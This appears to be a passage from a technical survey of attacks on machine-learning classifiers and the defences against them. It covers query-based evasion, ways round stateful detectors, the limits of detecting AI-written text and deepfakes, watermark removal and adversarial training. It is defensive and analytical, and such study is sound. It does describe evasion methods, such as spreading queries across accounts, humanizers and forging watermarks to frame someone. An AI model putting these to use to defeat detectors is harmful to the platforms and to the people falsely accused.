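Delaying the answers slows an attacker who needs each answer to choose the next query. At one answer a day, the 328 queries of the fastest attack in the earlier table would take almost 11 months. Attacks that test many random points can send a batch at once, so the number of rounds matters more for them than the number of queries. The delay also makes honest users wait, or leaves harmful posts online until the decision arrives.

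Hiding the scores has little effect on honest users, since most of them need only the decision. It forces the attacker to search along the boundary, which usually takes more queries and produces more flags. It doesn't stop an attack that uses a substitute model.

### Detecting related queries

An attacker searching for a small change has to send many nearly identical inputs. A service can store a fingerprint of each query and reject any new one too similar to an earlier one, without judging whether either is malicious. Eykholt and colleagues tested a detector that stored 50 queries. The score-based attack, which had always succeeded before, now succeeded in 24 of 100 trials on the ordinary classifier and 13 on the hardened one. The detector raised no false alarms on 117,577 photographs of landmarks. But users of a real service upload the same photo twice or several shots of the same object,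 so its false-alarm rate may be higher there.

The attacker can put harmless pictures between the related ones. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted enough of them to push the earlier related pictures out of the detector's memory, almost every attack succeeded. With a larger memory, the attacker has to send more harmless pictures.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found a more general weakness, that each rejection reveals something about the detector. Their attack first uses rejections to work out how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. It then spaces its queries just far enough apart and replaces any that the service still rejects. They tested four defences on collections of photographs, faces and malware. In most cases standard attacks never succeeded, but for every combination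 of defence and collection, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

For faces, as usual, impersonating someone was harder than avoiding recognition. Against one defence, a decision-only attack made the model misidentify a face in 98% of cases, with an average of 167 queries per success. It made the model name a chosen person in 93% of cases, with an average of 8,931 queries. These were digital pictures, so the attacker could control every pixel.

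One of the defences kept a separate memory for each account and banned accounts that sent related queries. Feng and colleagues beat it by spreading standard attacks over fewer than 25 accounts, and the fastest attack needed only two. The other three defences only rejected queries, so a rejected attacker had to do little more than try again. Eykholt and colleagues object that a real service could respond to the early probing by becoming stricter or blocking the user. Rejections would then set the attacker back as much as flags, and an attack that depends on collecting rejections would look much less effective.

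Three later papers propose stronger detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that an attacker can disguise single queries but not the pattern of the whole sequence. *AdvQDet* (2024) tested a new similarity detector against six attacks adapted using Feng and colleagues' method. The attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against undefended models, but none succeeded against the detector, which caught them within three queries on average. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), adapted attacks found no adversarial example within 50,000 queries. Attacks may still be possible, according to the paper, but would probably need many more queries.

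These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the detectors. One of the defences that Feng and colleagues broke also had a reported attacker success rate of 0%, but its designers hadn't tested the method that broke it. Even a perfect detector of related queries would miss a single input prepared on a substitute model, because there would be no other queries to relate it to.

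### What the 2021 anti-phishing contest measured

Query counts don't include the attacker's own work. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which nine participants altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The altered pages had to look exactly like the originals. Participants earned a point for each detector that scored a page below 0.1, and ties went to the participant who had used fewer queries.

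| Place | Points out of 70 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

Submitting every page to every detector took 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five complete submissions would take. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the system worked.

The winning team, also from Kaspersky, considered training a substitute model but dropped the idea when it saw that the leader had reached full marks with 343 queries. Beating that count would leave too few queries to collect training data. The team relied instead on its knowledge of how phishers disguise pages and, by its own account, on luck. It submitted harmless pages to see how the detectors scored them, noticed that three detectors often gave the same score, and saved queries by no longer checking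 every page against all three. It then hid the encoded phishing page in a long passage of ordinary text, which made the mix of characters look more natural. The third-placed participant looked for a real website that passed all seven detectors and built the phishing page into its code.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the winning team, with 320 queries, was the last to submit its solution, that the team with 608 was the first, and that both relied only on their expertise. The winner may therefore have taken much longer in order to save 288 queries. At invented prices of one cent per query and $50 per hour of expert work, those queries are worth $2.88, or about three and a half minutes of work. An attacker paying for both would stop economising on queries long before the winner did, unless each query risked being flagged.

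Researchers rarely include this cost. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three reported any cost in money, and none counted human work.

### When a language model does the work

Language models could do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples on their own, a job that otherwise takes a specialist. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) examined a more routine part of the work, such as filling in forms, by having a language model operate web pages through an ordinary browser tool.

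Neither kind of test directly measures the hours an attacker would save. The contest teams had to use a few hundred answers to work out what hidden detectors responded to, and a model that is good at breaking a known defence may use queries inefficiently. A fair comparison would give people and models the same target and count the money, queries and human corrections needed for each successful evasion.

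Cheap labour can also make queries, rather than money, the attacker's main limit. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 for an evasion and uses 320 queries. A language model uses 320 queries per attempt and costs $20, but succeeds one time in ten, so each success takes an average of $200 and 3,200 queries. The model is the better choice against a service that ignores failed attempts, but if the service suspends accounts after a few flags, the attacker may have to pay the expert.

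## False alarms, rare attacks and overlapping classes

A service that suspends accounts after a few flags needs most of those flags to be right. When attacks are rare, this is hard even for a detector with low error rates, because the small share of harmless items it wrongly flags can outnumber all the attacks.

### Why most alarms can be false

An email provider scans 10 million messages a day, and one in 1,000 is malicious. Its filter flags 99% of the malicious messages and 1% of the harmless ones.

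| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |

Only 9,900 of the 109,800 alarms are right, or 9%. If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, the provider needs about 229 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all. The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

P(malicious | alarm) = bD / [bD + (1 − b)F]

Here b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. If D stays at 99%, F has to fall from 1% to about 0.011% for 90% of alarms to be correct.

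People who ignore the base rate may think an alarm from this filter is 99% likely to be right. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out what this mistake means for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He imagined a network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software catches all 20 of those records, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 means that only 66% of its alarms are right. Catching only 70% of the 20 records lowers that figure to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate.

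False alarms help an attacker even when the detector works, because staff may ignore a real alarm. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that this could happen even when fewer than half were false. He also mentioned old advice to burglars to try to get round an alarm system during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are less likely to react.

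The number of false alarms a service can accept depends on what it does with the inputs it flags. A filter that adds a warning to a message can be wrong much more often than one that deletes the message.

### What a stricter threshold gives the attacker

The provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the filter then misses more malicious messages. In the next table, harmless messages score 0 on average and malicious ones score 4.65. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

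| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alarms that are right | Malicious messages missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 99% | 9% | 100 |
| 3.74 | 0.009% | 82% | 90% | about 1,800 |

Those 1,800 messages get through without any effort by the attacker. The higher threshold also makes evasion easier. An attacker with an average malicious message has to reduce its score by 2.32 at the lower threshold but only 0.91 at the higher one, which allows a smaller change that is less likely to spoil the message.

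### Why accuracy and area under the curve hide the problem

A filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate on the provider's mail, while the filter that catches 99% of malicious messages is only 99% accurate. When a test set consists mostly of fakes, a detector that flags everything scores well instead. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 fake images and 21 real ones, so a program that always answers "fake" would be 79% accurate.

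The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over false-positive rates that no service would accept. A detector that scores 2% of harmless items above every malicious item, and the other 98% below, has an area of 0.98, yet it catches nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another detector scores 90% of malicious items above every harmless item and the rest as if they were harmless. Its area is only 0.95, but it catches 90% of malicious items at the same false-positive rate.

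A more useful figure is the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a detector of AI-written text, reports this rate at 1% false positives because false accusations are unacceptable in academic and forensic work. For the email provider, even a 1% false-positive rate is about 100 times too high.

A low false-positive rate is also hard to measure. If a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless items, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Confirming a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Deshmukh and colleagues used 21 real images, which is far too few, since one mistake changes the measured rate by almost five percentage points.

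A good detection rate at one threshold also doesn't help if the product ships with another. Deshmukh and colleagues found that some detectors were good at ranking fakes above real images but made poor decisions at their default threshold. A buyer who looked only at the area under the curve would have overrated them.

### When the classes overlap

Raising the threshold would not cause more missed attacks if harmless and malicious items never looked alike. The more they overlap, the worse even the best possible detector performs. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated this limit for AI-written text.

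They measure how far apart human and AI writing are by the total variation distance, TV, the same largest difference in probability that limits how well a system can reject imitations of ordinary behaviour. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Whichever texts a detector flags, an AI model can produce them at most TV more often than people do, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

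Plotting this limit for every false-positive rate, with the detection rate capped at 1, and taking the area under it gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. With TV = 0.2, the area can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The best possible detector can fall well short of these limits. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 60% of an AI model's social media posts and 40% of people's posts, and the posts are otherwise alike. TV is again 0.2, but the best area is 0.60. To keep false positives at 1%, a detector can flag only a random one in 40 of the posts with the phrase, so it catches 1.5% of the AI posts.

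Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people. They found smaller distances for larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but they sorted its vocabulary into just five groups to make the calculation feasible. This is thin evidence about current assistants, which developers train to answer helpfully as well as to imitate human text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites work in which commercial detectors mistook text from base models for human writing. Base models haven't had this further training, so detectors may rely partly on the assistants' style, which an attacker can avoid.

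### What more text can do

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to go on. A platform can look at a whole account, for example. If one source wrote all the posts, and each post is an independent sample, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially as the number of posts grows. The phrase from the example above then becomes much stronger evidence:

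| Posts from the account | TV | AI accounts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 0.69 | 37% |
| 101 | 0.96 | 96% |

The closer the two sources are, the more text is needed to tell them apart. Halving the total variation distance (TV) between single posts from each source roughly quadruples the number of posts the detector needs.

The two results are compatible, as Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the sources become more similar, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how to use any remaining difference. A longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but its error may not approach zero.

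The reply is most convincing for automated accounts that post a lot. It is less helpful for a single essay, because sentences by the same writer on the same subject aren't independent samples. An attacker can also spread posts over many accounts or mix AI posts with human ones.

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a large collection without knowing which texts are AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects its estimates for both kinds of detector error. For example, if a detector catches 90% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human ones and flags 3% of all pages, the simplest such correction gives a true AI share of (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. This estimate can be accurate even though about two thirds of the flagged pages are human-written.

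### Detectors of AI-written text

Commercial detectors now do well on text that comes straight from a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught every AI text and flagged none of the 200 human ones. By the 3/n rule, their false-positive rates could still be as high as 1.5%.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the same two products on the abstracts of 642 academic papers, 306 of them published in 2013–15, before AI writing tools spread. They had a language model rewrite each abstract, with or without the article for reference, and write a new abstract from the article. They then ran every version through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to get it past detectors. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

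| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The title overstates what the results show. Both detectors caught most of the newly written abstracts without flagging any original from 2013–15, but they failed almost completely once someone tried to evade them. Karr and colleagues tested only one humanizer, though, and didn't check whether its output still described the research correctly.

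Some of the flagged originals from 2023–25 may not be false alarms, since their authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so the field's usual style probably doesn't fully explain the recent flags.

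Detectors that do well on older models can also fail on newer ones. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) compares three methods at a false-positive rate of 1%. On news text, an established method caught 80.67% of passages from the older Llama 2 but only 2% from GPT-5-Chat. The paper's own method fell from 75.33% to 31.33%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the established method caught 4% of the GPT-5-Chat passages, slightly fewer than random flagging would catch at that rate.

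Paraphrasing can bring AI text closer to human text, as the overlap argument predicts. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased AI-written passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). At a 1% false positive rate, one trained detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 60%. For detectors that use a language model's word probabilities without further training, the area under the curve fell from 0.965 to 0.252. An area below 0.5 means they usually rated the paraphrased AI text as more human than the human text. The paraphrases did not always preserve the content well, with only about 70% of ratings for this at 4 or 5 out of 5.

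*Humanized but Still True?* cites a finding that plain paraphrasing can work against the attacker by making text easier for one detector to flag, whereas paraphrasing guided by a detector's output evades even robust detectors.

### People wrongly accused

The probability that a flagged student used AI depends on how many students use it. Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A flag is right about 16% of the time if 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time if half are. Teachers usually don't know what share of essays are AI-written, and they can't read a score of "98% AI-generated" as the probability that a student used AI unless the detector was calibrated on similar students.

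Even a much lower false-positive rate adds up over a degree. At 1%, an honest student who hands in 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style, most students face a smaller risk and a few get flagged repeatedly.

Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers without AI. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI text.

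These figures are for detectors from 2023. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for essays in a graduate admissions test. They found that the detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native speakers. Schnell points out that Jiang and colleagues designed and tested their detectors for one standardised kind of essay, while Liang and colleagues tested general products. A school can't assume that its own students' essays resemble those in either study.

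The false-positive rate also depends on which detector results count as accusations and how AI text is defined. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors rarely labeled human essays "AI". Also counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results raised one detector's false-positive rate about tenfold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that false positives remain a major problem, especially under definitions that don't depend simply on who first wrote the text.

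Karr and colleagues argue that students who openly use AI to polish their own work are more likely to be punished than cheats who use a humanizer. Their figures support this if the school permits such polishing. But they asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar, and some schools would forbid it.

A teacher can get better evidence than the essay alone provides. Schnell suggests looking at drafts and asking the student to explain an argument or apply it to a new example. A nervous student may do badly in such a conversation, but it can show whether the student understands the work, which analyzing the finished text cannot.

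### Images, audio and video from the wild

A liveness check can ask for another selfie, but a detector of synthetic media usually has only a file that strangers have already copied, cropped and compressed. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for the best open-source detector for each kind of material and for the best commercial product.

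| Material | Open-source detector, original test data | Same detector, material from the wild | Best commercial detector, material from the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Users mostly submitted files they couldn't judge, so detectors might do better on a random sample from the same sites. The audio figures may overstate how well commercial products perform, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label clips they couldn't trace to a source. Training the open-source audio detector on part of the new material raised its area under the curve from 0.58 to 0.92, which means outdated training data caused much of the original failure.

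The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. The second figure was so high partly because about 63% of the images in the collection were fake, and it implies a false-positive rate of roughly 1%. At that rate, on a platform where one image in 1,000 is fake, only about 7% of its alarms would be right.

Detectors also do poorly in newer tests. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) evaluated 12 academic detectors on real-world deepfakes, and the highest area under the curve was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos that had been through simulated social media compression. The fakes came from current generators, and the real footage included optical flaws from cameras. No detector handled both the new content and the compression, and most of those built on vision-language models, which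 process images and text together, classified most fakes as real.

Compression can remove the faint pixel patterns that many detectors rely on. According to *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing an image and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered the results of trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. Many platforms compress every upload, so an attacker may not have to do this.

A flawed test can hide the problem. In one widely used collection, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones aren't, so a detector can learn to tell file formats apart. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that compression appeared to improve one method on this collection, but saving all the images in the same format removed about half of that improvement. A related method's area under the curve fell from 0.835 to 0.775 as compression increased.

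Some detectors hold up much better under compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average area under the curve above 0.92 at the strongest video compression it tested. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that, after heavy JPEG compression, its own image detector still classified 73.82% to 84.71% of images correctly for three difficult generators and was almost perfect on several others. So detection can still work after compression, but neither result gives the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate.

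Neural codecs, which compress sound with a trained network, also leave patterns in real speech that resemble those in some synthetic speech. Researchers often pass real recordings through such a codec, label the results fake and train detectors on them. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained this way were the most fragile under codec compression, because they had learned to recognise the codec. If phone services adopt neural codecs, such a detector could flag real callers as fake.

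Small edits inside a real photograph are harder still to detect. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) tested three detectors on photographs in which AI had replaced one region, and they achieved areas under the curve between 0.57 and 0.68 even without compression. Most of the picture is genuine, so a detector that judges the whole image has little evidence of the edit.

### What watermarks and signatures change

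The overlap limit applies to whatever the detector can observe, so the makers of AI models can make detection easier by adding a signal. In one type of text watermark, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, and the model chooses green ones more often. Readers don't notice, but software that has the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 words by a person will contain about 100 green ones. A count of 130 or more would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts, if the words behave like independent coin flips.

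This allows a very low false-positive rate, which is difficult to achieve with ordinary detectors. It also increases TV, because watermarked text differs more from human writing. But paraphrasing with a different model replaces many of the green words. If the count falls to 110, about 9% of human texts would contain that many by chance. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment, repeated paraphrasing reduced the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate.

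Watermarks can also lead to false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model many times and learned enough of its watermarking rule to write text that the detector flagged as the model's. They describe an even simpler attack on detectors that search a database of everything a model has written. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay, which puts a close copy in the database, and then accuse the student of using the model.

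Watermarks also identify only the output of models that add them. Deshmukh and colleagues stress that marking is voluntary and does nothing about the unmarked material already in circulation. Ordinary detectors may also come to depend on the marks. In *RobustSora* (2025), all ten models tested were 5 to 8 points less accurate at detecting AI videos after the generators' watermarks were removed.

Signed provenance helps honest people show where a file came from. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's history. Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. For example, a writer can retype an AI-written essay in a program that records every keystroke.

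A missing signature is weak evidence of a fake while few people use the system. Suppose 5% of genuine photographs carry a valid record and no fakes do. The lack of a record then multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 95% of genuine photographs carried a record, the odds would rise by a factor of 20. That would be strong evidence, but it would also cast suspicion on honest people whose photographs lack a record, including those who use older cameras and those who removed the record to protect a source.

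## Making the classifier harder to mislead

Where there is no watermark or signature to check, defenders can try to make the classifier harder to mislead by training it on attacked inputs, proving that small changes won't alter its answer, or choosing features that are hard to fake. These measures reduce accuracy, require more computing or slow the classifier down, and many defences that looked strong failed once somebody designed an attack specifically for them.

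### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over all ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label and δᵢ is the attacker's change. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the loss, and the defender picks the parameters that minimize this worst loss.

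Training alternates between altering images to mislead the classifier and adjusting the classifier to label them correctly. The software adds a small random change to each image in a batch, then shifts every pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has changed by more than ε from the original, the software sets it back to that limit. After about ten such steps, it adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. It has to compute new changes for the next batch, because changes that misled the classifier before the adjustment may not mislead it afterward.

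We don't need to search for the worst change to a linear classifier's input, because it always lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁. A feature with weight w that favours the correct class by μ on average adds |w|μ to that score, and an attacker who can change the feature by up to ε can remove |w|ε. The feature is therefore worth using only if μ is larger than ε.

Suppose a classifier has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 100 weak features that each average +0.1 in the first class and −0.1 in the second. Every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each one by 0.2.

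| Features used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 101, weighted by strength | 92% | 44% |
| Strong feature only | 84% | 79% |

Adversarial training leads to the second classifier. It gives up the useful but fragile features, and some ordinary accuracy with them.

### How robust image classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. In its best-known test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker knows the whole model and can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. In April 2026 the leading entry classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scored 87.14% and 44.04%. An ordinary network on the list scored 94.78% and 0%.

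There has been real progress, but an attacker can still turn about a fifth of the best model's correct answers into wrong ones. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported slightly better results, 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images and 74.97% under attack, which the April leaderboard doesn't include. Recent gains can be small, as in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which raised one network's accuracy under attack from 67.31% to 67.86%.

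Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading entry scores 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack. Larger changes to the images also reduce accuracy. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller network design given ten-step training scored 46.95% under attack on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8, 22.29% at 16 and 11.48% at 32, where guessing would score about 10%.

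Perfect accuracy under attack isn't a sensible goal, because some of the changes an attacker is allowed to make alter what the image shows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes this accuracy levelling off near 90% as models and training sets grow, partly because some altered images also fool people.

### What the robustness costs

Papers on robust models rarely compare them with ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard. The table covers only those for which Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

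| Images and limit on the change | Models | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet (large photographs), 4 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 points |

The networks also differed in training methods and data, so adversarial training may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. The most robust models lose less. The top ten for CIFAR-10 average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model of any design. They still make about 13 times as many errors, and a similar increase would be too much for an email filter that needs a false-positive rate near 0.01%.

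Running ten attack steps per batch makes training take roughly 11 times as much computation. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their best model for 10,000 rounds on a large block of Google's AI chips. If each round covers 50,000 images, training would take about 43 hours at their reported speed, even though the images are only 32 × 32 pixels. Much of their success came from extra data. A smaller model scored 56.85% under a 40-step attack when they trained it on the original images alone, and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images came from an image generator. This fits the earlier argument that a robust classifier needs more examples than an accurate one.

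A single large attack step takes much less computation than ten small ones. In the 2025 comparison of training methods, a one-step method scored 22.68% on CIFAR-100 at a limit of 8, almost matching the 23.78% for ten-step training. At a limit of 32, the one-step method scored 0% and ten-step training scored 4.13%.

### A guarantee within a radius

Certified smoothing gives a proof of robustness, which adversarial training does not, since a better attack may succeed where a ten-step attack failed. The service makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. RobustBench's documentation cites Cohen and colleagues (2019) as an example of work with such a provable guarantee.

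Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. An attacker's change δ moves all the copies, but if δ is small compared with σ, the noise makes the old and new copies hard to tell apart. The probability of the top answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the runner-up's can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up can't win until these two limits meet, which happens when the L2 norm of δ reaches

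R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. But the service estimates the probabilities from a sample of copies, so there is a small chance that this guarantee is wrong.

More noise doesn't always help, because it also makes the copies harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 lowers p_A to 0.7 and raises p_B to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

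A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. A change within that radius, spread evenly over all of them, can alter each by only 0.0017, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Patterned glasses that cover 6% of the picture and alter the values there by 0.3 produce a change with an L2 norm of about 28, more than 40 times the radius. The proof doesn't cover such glasses, however natural they look. It also shows only that changes within the radius won't alter the classifier's answer, not that the answer is right.

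Another kind of proof guarantees that one small network on RobustBench correctly classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images under any change of up to 8 per pixel. The standard attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is almost exact. But the network is only 44.73% accurate on unaltered images, and its accuracy there is less than half that of the leading entry.

### Detecting the altered inputs

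A service could also try to recognise altered inputs and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods and defeated them all.

Two of the methods trained on altered images. One added an extra class for them, and the other trained a separate detector. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of altered images when the attacker ignored the defence. On CIFAR-10, they wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images when set to catch 70% of altered ones.

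Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the separate detector as if they were one network. They gave this network an extra class, "altered", with the score

(detector's score + 1) × highest ordinary class score

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 12 and wins, so the service rejects the image. If the detector's score is −0.25, the extra class gets 6 and the image passes. An attacker who makes the combined network choose a particular ordinary class has misled both the classifier and the detector. This attack worked every time on the digits, and so did a direct attack on the network with the extra class. The average L2 norm of the changes rose from 2.05 without a defence to 2.31 and 2.26, respectively.

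Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not account for the defence. Against adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

A detector that does well against one set of attacks can still do badly against others. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), detectors missed at most 7% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by the standard set of attacks, but 41% to 55% of those altered by two attacks that search for very small changes.

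Testing a defence with adaptive attacks became the expected standard, but designers don't always do this well. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that several defences failed even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

### Hidden gradients

Some defences make the gradient useless to the attacker without making the classifier any harder to mislead. Suppose a detector turns its score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and flags anything above one half. For an item with a score of 1, the slope of p is about 0.2. If the defender multiplies every score by 70, the detector flags exactly the same items, but the slope for this item falls to about 4 × 10⁻³¹. An attack that uses the slope of p may stop because this is so close to zero, but one that uses the slope of s works as well as before.

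Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, report that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, and attribute this to gradients that were 10³⁰ times smaller. Carlini and Wagner's attack works from the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, so it largely avoids these small gradients.

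Testers can compare attacks that use only the model's answers (black-box) with attacks that use the whole model (white-box). If the black-box attacks do better, the gradient is probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) builds this comparison into a testing tool. The standard attack set, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. One model was 49.10% accurate under the most effective single attack and 47.97% accurate under all four together.

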